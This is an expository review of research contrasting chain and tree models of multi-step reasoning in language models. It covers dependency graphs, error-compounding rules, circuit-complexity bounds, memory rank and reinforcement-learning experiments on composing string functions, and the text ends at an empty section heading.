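# Chains or trees: two models of multi-step reasoning in language models

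## Two descriptions of multi-step reasoning and what each predicts

Multi-step reasoning means solving a problem through intermediate results, as when someone adds up a column of figures to find its average. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, write text one fragment (a "token") at a time and often reason this way in arithmetic, programming and formal proof. Researchers describe this reasoning either as a chain, in which the model applies each skill to the result of the previous one, or as a tree, in which the model solves separate parts and then combines them. The two descriptions give different accounts of what makes a problem hard and what a model must already have learned to solve an unfamiliar one.

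Two expressions show the difference. Each contains four numbers and one addition, one multiplication and one subtraction.

((A + B) × C) − D

(A + B) × (C − D)

Let A = 2, B = 3, C = 7 and D = 4. The first expression runs 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 × 7 = 35, then 35 − 4 = 31, and each step after the first uses the previous result. The second runs 2 + 3 = 5, then 7 − 4 = 3, then 5 × 3 = 15. Its addition and subtraction don't depend on each other, so either could come first, but the multiplication needs both results.

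A dependency graph has one node per step and an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. The first expression's graph is a chain, a single path from the addition to the multiplication to the subtraction. The second expression's graph has an arrow from the addition to the multiplication and another from the subtraction to the multiplication. This is a tree, in which separately computed parts meet at nodes, up to one final result at the root. A graph merges where one step needs several earlier results, as the multiplication does in the second expression. It branches where several later steps use the same result, as when a program computes a total once and uses it for both an average and a percentage.

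*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms formally. Each node has a skill, which is a function. The function takes as input whatever the problem supplies at that node and the outputs of all the steps with arrows into it. In the first expression, the multiplication takes C from the problem and A + B from the previous step. The arrows cannot form a cycle, and any graph that is not a single path counts as a "branch-merge graph".

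The depth of a problem is the number of steps on the longest path through its graph. The first expression has depth three and the second depth two, although both take three steps. What counts as a step is a matter of convention. An atomic skill is an operation that a study treats as indivisible, such as one arithmetic operator or one function that rearranges a string of letters. If each arithmetic operator is an atomic skill, multiplying 47 by 86 is a single step, though most people would need several.

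In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) draw each expression as a tree with the numbers at its tips and the last operation at its root. They call the tree left-heavy, balanced or right-heavy according to which side of the root holds more of the numbers. ((A + B) × C) − D is left-heavy, (A + B) × (C − D) is balanced, and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) is right-heavy. The dependency graph of the right-heavy expression is a chain, like that of the left-heavy one, because the subtraction uses the result of C ÷ D and the outer division uses the result of the subtraction. Four of the five ways to bracket four numbers give chains. Left-heavy and right-heavy expressions of this size differ only in whether the longer part is written to the left or the right of the last operation.

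### Task, trace and internal computation

Language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The name "chain of thought" can be misleading, because all written text is a sequence, even the solution to a tree-shaped problem. A linear trace therefore does not show that the problem was a chain, or that the network computed its answer as one.

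He and colleagues make the point with topological orderings, which are orders of steps in which no step comes before one that it needs. A valid trace is one such ordering of the dependency graph. A chain has exactly one, the expression (A + B) × (C − D) has two, and a fully balanced expression with eight numbers and seven operations has 80. Whichever of the 80 the model picks, it writes seven lines in sequence, which look just like the seven lines of a chain. They differ only in which results the lines use, because in a tree at least one line uses a result from before the line directly above it.

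The structure of the task has its own ambiguity. A + B + C + D can be a chain of three additions, or two sums and then the sum of those. Park and colleagues deal with this by rewriting all algebraically interchangeable expressions in one standard form before they compare shapes, so the shape they report for a solution is partly a product of their rules. (They checked that a different set of rules left their main findings in place.)

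Inside the network, a model passes numbers through many layers to produce each token, and it can work on several parts of a problem in parallel. It could compute A + B and C − D at once while its text lists them in turn, or settle on an answer before the text gets there. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. On school-level word problems with six written steps, what the model wrote after the fifth step had negligible or negative causal influence on its final answer. Its internal states kept tracking the logic of the task past that point but did not inform the output.

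A claim that "the model reasons in a chain" could be about the structure of the task set by the experimenter, the text, or the network's internal activity, and published work does not always make clear which. Evidence about one of these structures settles little about the other two.

### The product rule and its rival

In its simplest form, the chain account assumes that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that any error makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer after *N* steps is then *p*^*N*. At 0.95 per step, that is about 0.86 for three steps, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule as a proposition with error rate ε, so that the chance of success is (1 − ε)^*N*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*N*).

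The derivation requires only that every step be correct, so it applies even if the steps don't form a path. Both expressions at the head of this section therefore have a predicted success rate of 0.86. If different operations have different success rates, the two predictions are still equal, because each is the product of the same three numbers. In this model, a problem's difficulty depends on how many operations it has and which ones they are, but not on how they are arranged.

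*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out what the rule implies for long tasks. The number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing is log 0.5 divided by log *p*. This is about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%, so a small gain in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

Real models do both better and worse than the product rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents, on tasks that they carry out through a series of actions with software tools. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the product rule gives 0.758^4, or 33%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same crude calculation gives 34%. Models may also notice and correct their mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*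 points out, and the rule doesn't account for that.

Success falls below *p*^*N* when step accuracy is lower in longer tasks, even if every step so far is correct. The usual explanation is that early errors cause later ones. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) calls *p*^*N* an optimistic estimate because one mistake corrupts the context for every later step. This reasoning is shaky, because if a single mistake already ruins the answer, later mistakes cannot reduce the success rate further. A result in *Beyond pass@1* fits lower step accuracy better. GLM-4.5 Air broke off before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, and errors from earlier subtasks cannot explain this because there were none.

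On the tree account, shape matters even when the number and kind of steps are fixed, but the account doesn't by itself predict which shape should be harder. There are good arguments for opposite answers. A balanced tree is shallower, so no result depends on a long line of earlier ones, which should make it easier. But the solver must also remember A + B while working out C − D, which a chain never requires. He and colleagues count this need to return to an earlier result as a difficulty on top of length. Park and colleagues emphasize planning. Someone who writes A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) from left to right has to commit to "A ÷" before producing the complicated part that justifies it, which they call the lookahead bottleneck. In their experiments, balanced shapes were easiest and right-heavy ones hardest. A difference between shapes would therefore refute the simple product rule but would not show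 which tree account is right.

It would not refute every version of the idea that errors accumulate, either. He and colleagues prove that a model's failure rate on a composed task is at most its error rate on single steps multiplied by a "coverage factor", which measures how rare the situations in the longer task are in single-step training. When training matches those situations as well as it can, the factor equals the number of steps, so three steps at 5% error fail at most 15% of the time (the product rule gives 14.3%). Merging can raise the factor, since a step that draws on two earlier results may face inputs that single-step training seldom or never included. Shape then matters because of what the model was trained on, which is a weaker claim than that some shapes are hard in themselves. The two claims are not easy to tell apart in an experiment.

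### Where the dispute arose

The disagreement began over training. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and these studies concern the training that follows. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given solutions. Rejection fine-tuning uses the model's own solutions. Experimenters sample many, discard those with wrong answers and train the model on the rest. In these studies, reinforcement learning has the model try problems during training and rewards it for correct answers. It also uses the failed attempts, by making the model less likely to repeat what it wrote in them.

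Many papers measure the outcome with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has about an 81% chance of passing at *k* = 32, so a high pass@k shows that the model can find a solution but is little evidence that it does so reliably.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Their atomic skills were 25 string functions with uninformative names. For example, func_16 collapses repeated letters. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on. They found that reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems carried over to higher levels, but rejection fine-tuning barely did.

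In December 2025 Park and colleagues objected that this work and several similar studies treat composition as mere "chaining". In nested functions, the number of skills, the number of steps and the depth are always equal, so success at Level 4 cannot show whether a model has learned to combine skills in new ways or only to carry out more steps. They proposed distinguishing length generalisation, which is success on problems with more steps than any seen in training, from compositional generalisation, which is success on new combinations of known skills at a problem size already seen in training. They also criticised these studies for treating all atomic skills as equally hard, even though division is harder than addition.

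The objection is right about depth and length but somewhat unfair to Yuan and colleagues. They divided their functions into two groups, trained on compositions of one group, and tested on compositions of the other. Their Level 2 test therefore required new combinations of known skills at a familiar size, which is compositional generalisation by the critics' own definition, although the compositions did not vary in shape. The critics also target the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025), but their objection applies less well there. Its composed problems require two skills in one integrated solution, and models that had mastered each skill separately mostly failed them. The objection still partly applies, because going from one skill to two also increases the number of skills.

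Researchers use chains mostly because they are simple to generate, a program can check the answer, and a single number controls the difficulty. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second. *Select and Improve* (2026) strings together several small algebra problems that the model must solve in order, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses strings of functions four and five deep. Hardly anyone defends the chain as a theory of how models reason. Yuan and colleagues list among their limitations that structures in real reasoning are more varied than theirs. *LEAD* (2026) comes closest to defending the chain as a theory, arguing that difficulty grows mainly with the number of steps to execute, but it limits this claim to long algorithmic tasks and puzzles.

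Concern about length predates today's models. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. They used recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads its input word by word, and tested three kinds of novelty separately. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% right. When they trained on commands requiring up to 22 actions and tested on those requiring 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%. In the third test, the training data included "jump" only on its own but other verbs in many combinations, and the score on new commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the score was 90.3%, apparently because the turning action also occurs in many other commands. Networks could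 thus fail at recombination and length separately, although the tests did not fully isolate the two, since some of the longer commands also paired phrases that had never occurred together. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that tested only new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again found that the networks did not learn compositionally.

A second precursor, Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), leaves out structure and assumes that each piece of text requires a random, unordered set of *k* skills. It measures a model's competence on a pair of skills by its success rate on questions about texts that need both. Under their assumptions, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the avoidable part of a model's prediction error, and the larger model then handles pairs of skills about as well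 as the smaller one handled single skills. The proof doesn't need to define what it means to combine skills, which Arora and Goyal consider an advantage. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues turned the idea into a test in which a model must, for example, write two sentences about sewing that contain a modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor. An unordered set of skills may be enough to describe such a task, but it is not enough for arithmetic, because ((A + B) × C) − D and (A + B) × (C − D) use the same set of skills. Arora and Kaur, who both worked on *Skill-Mix*, later wrote the paper that made shape central.

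*Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) had already contrasted composing with sequencing, but in a different sense. In its example, a Pac-Man player must collect food and avoid ghosts at the same time, which neither a chain nor a tree of steps describes very well.

### Comparisons that could decide

The simplest test keeps the number and kind of steps fixed and varies the shape, as the two opening expressions do. Under the product rule, accuracy must be the same across shapes. The comparison can mislead in two ways. First, random generation yields some shapes far more often than others, so a model may do better on a shape because it has trained on it more. Second, the task may require more than carrying out steps. Park and colleagues use Countdown, a game in which the player gets several numbers and a target and must find an expression that reaches it. The model has to find the shape itself,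 so it could fail on one that is hard to find but easy to compute. The string problems of Yuan and colleagues avoid this because the prompt gives the shape.

A different approach is to withhold some shapes from training and test on them at a familiar size. If knowing the operations and passing results along were all that mattered, a model would do as well on an unseen shape as on a familiar one. A model that has practised A ÷ B + C + D has in effect practised A ÷ B + C, so Park and colleagues removed that three-number pattern together with 14 related four-number patterns. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) holds out "composition signatures", each of which fixes which string functions a problem uses and how they fit together, while the functions stay familiar. A new signature can be an old shape with different functions in it, and success on one of those would show compositional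 generalisation but would not be evidence about shape. Both accounts can accommodate success on a new shape, so failure would be more informative, provided the model handles familiar shapes of the same size that use the same operations.

Switching notation changes the order in which an expression is written without changing the task. Ordinary arithmetic puts each operator between its two operands, while prefix notation puts it before both, so A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) becomes div(A, sub(B, div(C, D))) and ((A + B) × C) − D becomes sub(mul(add(A, B), C), D). The dependency graphs stay the same, so the product rule predicts no change. If depth makes a shape hard, balanced expressions should keep their advantage. If the difficulty comes from planning ahead, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions should close, because prefix notation requires the model to commit to every operator before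 writing its operands. Park and colleagues ran this comparison and another that kept the puzzles but replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. If the order of difficulty changes with the training method, the shape of the problems alone cannot explain it.

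## Mathematical results on computing chains and trees

A balanced tree has less depth than a chain but needs more memory, and theorists can quantify both. They choose a type of machine, work out how much of a resource it needs as problems grow, and try to prove that less would not be enough.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) did this for three kinds of neural network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, in a series of layers. A recurrent network carries a limited memory from each item of its input to the next. The third is a transformer with very few layers that can write intermediate tokens before its answer. As the problem grows, the ordinary transformer needs more layers, the recurrent network more memory, and the shallow transformer more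 intermediate tokens.

### Compositional reasoning questions

The problems in this comparison are called compositional reasoning questions. Each is a tree with a short list of numbers, a vector, at every node. The nodes at the tips, called leaves, hold given facts. Every other node is a sub-question about the nodes directly below it, its children. Yehudai and colleagues define the answer recursively:

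- The answer at a leaf is the leaf's own vector.
- The answer at a sub-question is whichever of its children's answers best matches the sub-question's vector. The match between two vectors is their inner product: multiply the corresponding entries and add up the results.

The answer at the root is the answer to the whole question. One of their examples in ordinary language is the question "Which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" Finding the elevation of each state's highest mountain is a separate sub-question, and the root compares the fifty results.

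Choosing the best match is enough to evaluate Boolean formulas, which combine true and false values with AND, OR and NOT. The vector (1, 0) represents true and (0, 1) represents false. Every OR node has the vector (1, 0), and every AND node has (0, 1). An OR node then has an inner product of 1 with a true child and 0 with a false one, so it outputs true whenever it has a true child. Similarly, an AND node matches false better, so it outputs true only if both children are true. In (true OR false) AND false, the OR node outputs true, and the AND node then outputs false. NOT takes a few extra nodes. The translation lengthens the formula by at most a constant factor, so a network that could answer every compositional reasoning question could also evaluate every Boolean formula.

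A more general version lets each node apply any operator from a fixed set. It covers modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. In modular arithmetic, (A + B) × (C − D) and ((A + B) × C) − D both belong to the family.

### Layers and depth

In a transformer, each token uses attention to read from other tokens that match it in some respect. In the construction by Yehudai and colleagues, every token stands for one node and has labels for the node itself, its parent and its depth. In the first layer, the deepest sub-questions read from their children and take the best-matching answer. The network then relabels these sub-questions as leaves. The next layer does the same one level up, and so on to the root.

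One layer answers all the sub-questions on a level, however many there are, so the number of layers needed depends only on depth. The balanced expression with four numbers needs two layers, while a four-number chain needs three. With 1,024 numbers, a balanced expression needs 10 layers and a chain needs 1,023.

Whether a better-designed network could do the task with a fixed number of layers depends on an unsolved problem about logic circuits. TC0 and NC1 are classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. In both, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*. A TC0 circuit has a fixed number of layers, but each gate can take any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are on. An NC1 circuit has gates with at most two inputs, and the number of layers can grow in proportion to log *n*. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1. Theorists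 generally assume that some NC1 problems are not in TC0, but nobody has proved it.

The proof combines two older results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC0 problems, given reasonable limits on its size and numerical precision. Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is as hard as any problem in NC1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answered every compositional reasoning question would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

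The circuit question was still open in August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. One way to settle it would be to prove that, for a single ε above zero, evaluating Boolean formulas takes at least *n*^(1+ε) wires at every fixed number of layers. The best comparable bound is for parity, the problem of telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but its exponent falls as circuits get deeper, from about 1.17 at two layers to about 1.01 at five. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain polynomials are to compute. But in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC0 and NC1 are classes of that kind.

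Even if TC0 and NC1 do differ, the lower bound is weaker than the construction might suggest. It rules out a fixed number of layers for the whole family, but it doesn't show that a tree of depth 1,000 needs anything like 1,000 layers. Yehudai and colleagues write in their discussion that layers must increase with the depth of the tree, which goes further than their theorem. Some long chains are easy. In (((a AND b) OR c) AND d) OR e, continued to any length, a true input at an OR step makes the result true regardless of what came before, and a false input at an AND step makes it false. The last such input decides the answer, and a network can look for it in all positions at once. (If there is none, the answer is simply a.)

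### Memory rank

A recurrent network reads each input only once, so it has to store any result that it will need later. The memory rank of a tree is the fewest intermediate results that a machine must store at once when it evaluates the tree in the best order. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two children have ranks *a* and *b*, with *a* at least as large as *b*, the node's rank is

max(*a*, *b* + 1).

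The formula comes from computing the more demanding child first, which takes *a* places in memory. Its result then occupies one place while the machine computes the other child, which takes *b* more.

In ((A + B) × C) − D, the addition has two leaves as children, so its rank is max(0, 0 + 1) = 1. The multiplication and the subtraction each have children of rank 1 and 0, so their rank is max(1, 0 + 1) = 1. A chain has rank 1 at any length because the machine keeps only a running result. In (A + B) × (C − D), the addition and the subtraction each have rank 1, so the multiplication has rank max(1, 1 + 1) = 2. A balanced tree with eight numbers joins two trees of rank 2, so it has rank 3.

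The rank rises only where two children have equal rank, so each increase of one requires at least twice as many numbers. An expression with a million numbers therefore cannot have a rank above 19. Compiler designers use a nearly identical quantity, the Ershov number, to find the minimum number of processor registers an expression needs. The Ershov number is always one higher than the rank, because raw inputs take up registers too.

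Yehudai and colleagues build a five-layer recurrent network whose memory works as a stack. When the network reaches an operator, it takes the top two values off the stack and puts the result back. The memory it needs is proportional to the memory rank, and they prove that no recurrent network can do the task with much less. In a balanced tree, the path from the last leaf to the root passes through one sub-question per level. When the network reads that leaf, it has already read all the leaves under the other child of each sub-question. Any of those results could decide the final answer, so the network must have kept at least one bit for each. For trees of other shapes, they find a balanced tree inside the larger one, as deep as the memory rank, and let the remaining nodes pass values up unchanged.

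All this assumes that the inputs arrive in the best order. A machine that has to work from left to right always computes the left child first, so the recursion becomes max(*left*, *right* + 1). For A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), this gives 1 for C ÷ D, 2 for the subtraction and 3 for the outer division, because the machine has to keep A and B while it computes C ÷ D. In the best order, which starts with C ÷ D, the expression needs only one place.

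The table gives the values for four numbers, with those for eight in brackets.

| Shape | Depth | Memory rank | Memory from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-heavy chain | 3 (7) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Balanced tree | 2 (3) | 2 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Right-heavy chain | 3 (7) | 1 (1) | 3 (7) |

None of the three columns reproduces the order that Park and colleagues observed, with balanced shapes easiest and right-heavy ones hardest. Ranking by depth makes the balanced tree easiest but doesn't distinguish the two chains. Ranking by left-to-right memory makes the right-heavy chain hardest, but the left-heavy one easiest. A combination of depth and memory could fit, though three shapes provide only a weak test. Park and colleagues' models also had to find and write an expression rather than read one.

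Some reading orders require more memory than left to right. One example uses a balanced tree whose lowest nodes are ANDs of two inputs each and whose other nodes are all ORs, so the answer is true if both members of some pair are true. If the network reads the first member of every pair before any second member, its memory halfway through must contain every first member, since any of them could affect the answer. The proof treats the memory at that point as a message between two people who each know half of the inputs, and uses an older result that such a message cannot be shorter than the list of first members. The memory required is therefore proportional to *n*, while the best order needs only log *n*.

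### Writing intermediate tokens

A transformer can read any earlier token, so once it has written down a result, it can look it up instead of keeping it in memory. Yehudai and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to solve every compositional reasoning question with *n* nodes if the network can write *n* tokens. The network works from the deepest level up to the root. One layer answers a sub-question from its children, as in the deep transformer, and the other points to the next sub-question. Each written answer then serves as a leaf for the level above.

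A chain and a balanced tree with the same number of nodes take the same number of tokens. The tree's shallower depth saves time only for a machine that can work on several parts at once, and a model that writes its results one by one cannot do that in its text.

An earlier construction for arithmetic, by Feng and colleagues, copies out the whole remaining expression after each operation, which takes roughly *n* + (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … tokens, or about 5,000 for an expression of 100 symbols. The newer construction is shorter partly because its input is easier. Its labels already specify the tree, whereas Feng and colleagues' network has to parse an expression with brackets.

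The minimum number of tokens needed is only partly known. A shallow transformer that writes about log *n* tokens still cannot solve anything outside TC0, so it needs more than that if TC0 and NC1 differ. For networks whose numerical precision increases slightly with the length of the input, it is not known where the minimum lies between log *n* and *n*. For fixed precision, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) implies a minimum proportional to *n*. The paper began the systematic study of such minimums, using a simplified form of attention in which a token reads from a single other token at a time.

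*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises bounds of this type and notes that few are known. Parity, multiplication and finding a median all require a number of tokens at least proportional to *n*. Deciding whether a path connects one node to another in a directed graph without cycles requires a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of arrows times the logarithm of the number of nodes. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of all these minimums. The parity bound holds whatever shape the solution has, so the network has to write about as many tokens as there are bits, whether it combines them one after another or in pairs.

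### Turning trees into chains and back

David Barrington published a theorem in 1989 showing that any Boolean formula can be converted into a chain. A formula of depth *d* is equivalent to a sequence of at most 4^*d* permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Each step applies one of two permutations, depending on whether a single input is true. The full sequence returns the objects to their starting positions if the formula is false and moves them around a particular cycle if it is true.

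The main trick is how AND is handled. Given one sequence that represents a formula P and another that represents Q, we can represent P AND Q by performing the sequence for P, then the one for Q, then undoing P, then undoing Q. If P is false, its two parts do nothing and the two parts for Q cancel out. Likewise, if Q is false, the two parts for P cancel out. If both are true, the parts don't cancel, because the order of permutations matters. For instance, if P moves the objects along 1→2→3→4→5→1 and Q moves them along 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four parts together move them along 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle through all five places, so the same trick works one level up. Each AND uses four sequences from the level below, which is why 4^*d* appears. NOT adds no steps, and we can rewrite OR using AND and NOT.

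Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine can follow the chain with seven bits of memory, however large the formula. This is consistent with the lower bound for recurrent networks because the network in that theorem reads each input only once, while the chain returns to the same inputs many times. Every AND doubles the number of times that each input below it appears, so using less memory can require many more steps. A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs can turn into a chain of about a million steps.

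Converting a chain to a tree relies on associativity. An operation is associative if regrouping leaves the result unchanged, as in (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and composing permutations is associative. Combining eight permutations in turn takes seven steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Combining neighbours in pairs instead gives four permutations, then two, then one. This still takes seven combinations, but only three rounds. A thousand permutations take ten rounds. But the memory rank increases, from 1 to 3 for eight permutations.

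Subtraction is not associative, but regrouping still works if one combines the steps themselves instead of the numbers. In ((2 + 3) × 7) − 4, the last two steps amount to the function 7*x* − 4. A machine can finish this three-step chain in two rounds by building that function while it computes 2 + 3 = 5, and then substituting 5 for *x* to get 31.

This is worthwhile only if the combined function has a short description. Any series of additions, subtractions and multiplications by given numbers reduces to *ax* + *b*. Chains of string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues generally have no such short form. But when an intermediate result can take only a fixed number of values, a table with one entry per value can always describe the combined function. Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers with about log *n* layers can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed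 number of states that reads its input in order. Such a machine can answer a chain-shaped compositional reasoning question with vectors of fixed length, so the number of layers required need not grow faster than log *n*, even though the question's depth grows in proportion to *n*.

No step in a chain of permutations makes the earlier ones irrelevant, whereas a false input at an AND step does. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) used such problems to study what transformers can do without the content of their reasoning traces. It proves that replacing the trace with filler tokens or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to a ceiling set by the task, which is chance for the most sequential tasks. A trace that raises accuracy above the ceiling must contain tokens that build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input.

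The experiments trained small transformers from scratch to multiply lists of elements from finite groups, such as permutations of five objects. The networks were correct at every input length with a trace, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't mean that each permutation needs its own dependent step, because a trace that combined *n* permutations in pairs would have only about log *n* rounds of dependence.

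A chain and a tree can solve the same problem in different numbers of steps. A balanced formula with four inputs takes three steps as a tree and up to 16 as one of Barrington's chains. At 95% accuracy per step, the product rule predicts 86% success for the tree and 44% for a chain of 16. Applying the rule to a trained model therefore assumes that the model follows a particular procedure. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks regroup chains at all.

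### What can be computed and what training finds

These theorems show what a network can compute with some setting of its weights. The chain and tree accounts disagree about what models do after training, so the theorems alone cannot settle the dispute. For example, parity belongs to TC0, so the circuit argument does not imply that a shallow transformer needs written steps to compute it. But Amiri and colleagues cite evidence that transformers need such steps in practice for both parity and multiplication.

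The theorems also describe how requirements grow as problems get longer, while most experiments on shape use short problems. For an expression with four numbers, the deep construction needs two or three layers, and current language models have many more. If a model handles one four-number shape better than another, the theorems therefore give no reason to think it has too few layers. The cause is more likely to be its training data or the order in which it has to write. Yehudai and colleagues leave open what happens when transformers are trained on their problems, and whether the solutions they learn carry over to trees of other shapes and sizes.

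## Training experiments on chains of functions

Most of the evidence on what models learn about combining skills comes from experiments with nested functions. In the central experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught a model 25 string functions one at a time, then found that reinforcement learning on nested pairs taught it to combine them. Other groups have since found cases in which reinforcement learning did not help a model that had every separate skill. The difference in results depends largely on what the model could already do when reinforcement learning began.

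### Learning to nest string functions

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The functions are short programs that, for example, remove vowels (func_2), sort letters or double every letter.

The first stage taught the model single functions. Yuan and colleagues showed it a function's definition and a random string of three to ten letters, and asked for the output. They sampled ten answers to each of 50,000 problems, dropped the problems the model always solved, and kept the about 116,000 correct answers to the rest. Then they deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the shortened prompts and the correct answers. To reproduce the reasoning about a function such as func_2 without its definition, the model had to memorise what the function does.

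The second stage used only some of the functions and never showed the model their definitions. The researchers tried reinforcement learning on single functions, on nested pairs and on an equal mix of the two, and compared these with rejection fine-tuning on pairs. Each run started from the same first-stage model. During reinforcement learning, the model saw no worked solutions. It made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward only when the final string was correct. The test had 256 problems at each level of nesting, all using the remaining functions.

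Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on anything deeper. Reinforcement learning on pairs brought accuracy to 64% on pairs, 27% on triples and about 15% on nests of four. The equal mix did about as well. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples, even after several rounds in which the model generated new solutions and trained on the correct ones.

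Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of mistake the model made. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the responses to triples. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, the model ignored the nesting altogether in most failures, typically working out one function and stopping. In most of the others, it misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it no longer ignored the nesting, and its main failure, at 55%, was getting an individual function wrong.

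The model seems to have learned to read nested notation and work from the inside out, although its written reasoning was less orderly. Given func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), it first removed the vowels, but then applied func_14 to the original string, as if the functions were separate, and applied func_10 to the result. It later returned to the nested expression, applied func_14 to the string without vowels and reached the correct answer, "hHtTkK". A chain would not predict this false start, even though the task itself was a chain.

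With more than two functions, accuracy falls faster than the product rule predicts. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on triples and 41% on nests of four, but the actual scores were 27% and 15%. Part of the reason may be that the strings get longer. Several functions lengthen the string, and two that double it turn ten letters into forty, so the outermost function in a deep nest often has to process more letters than any function in a pair. The experiment does not separate this effect from any difficulty caused by nesting itself.

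Yuan and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The first-stage model could already solve most pairs with enough attempts, and the gap between it and the model trained on single functions and pairs shrank as the number of attempts grew. On deeper nests the gap widened, and for nests of five it grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. So reinforcement learning made occasional success on pairs fairly reliable, and that reliability extended to problems that the first-stage model rarely or never solved.

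### Transfer to Countdown

The researchers then tested whether practice with string functions would help with Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target number. They first trained one version of the model on basic Countdown skills and string functions, then applied reinforcement learning on strings alone. The model solved about 17% of three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning, 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs. With four numbers, the model that had practised pairs solved about 6% and the others almost none. A model that had practised nesting string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely.

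Something general evidently carried over, but it is unclear from these results whether it has anything to do with trees, because the scores are not broken down by tree shape. A breakdown would add little for expressions with three numbers. These have two operations, one of which always needs the other's result, so they are chains however they are bracketed. Balanced trees first become possible with four numbers, where the success rate was 6%.

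Yuan and colleagues have also narrowed their claim about transfer. In the preprint's abstract, they say that the model had never trained on any compositional problems in the target task. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they say only that it had never trained on such problems with reinforcement learning. The narrower wording fits the data better, because a model that solves 17% of three-number puzzles beforehand can already combine operations to some extent.

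### More than longer chains

Park and colleagues object that researchers in such studies mistake length generalisation for compositional generalisation. The objection holds for the scores on triples and deeper nests, but not for the 64% on pairs, because those were new combinations of the size used in training.

These pairs may have been less new than they seemed, because the published list of 25 functions contains duplicates. Two of the functions repeat a string a given number of times, two rotate it, and two interleave it with another string. In each case the two programs differ but give the same outputs, so the list contains at most 22 distinct functions. If one duplicate was in the training set and the other was held out, the model had already trained on the held-out function under another name.

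Some pairs also require only one function. Sorting the letters of a reversed string gives the same result as sorting the original, and collapsing repeated letters does nothing to a string without repeats. A model that skips the inner function still answers such a problem correctly, which may explain part of the weaker models' scores on pairs. Rejection fine-tuning would then keep these answers as training examples, even though the model skipped a function. But an easy test alone cannot explain why one method scored 64% and another 15%, because the same test was used for both.

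Not every problem is a chain. The list counts joining two strings with "+" as a function, and one published example, labelled Level 2, interleaves two strings, removes the vowels from a third and joins the results. This is a small tree, because the join needs the results of two independent steps. The model trained on pairs solved it, while the model trained on single functions left out the second part. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many of their problems have this form or how accuracy on them compares with accuracy on chains.

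### Are single skills enough?

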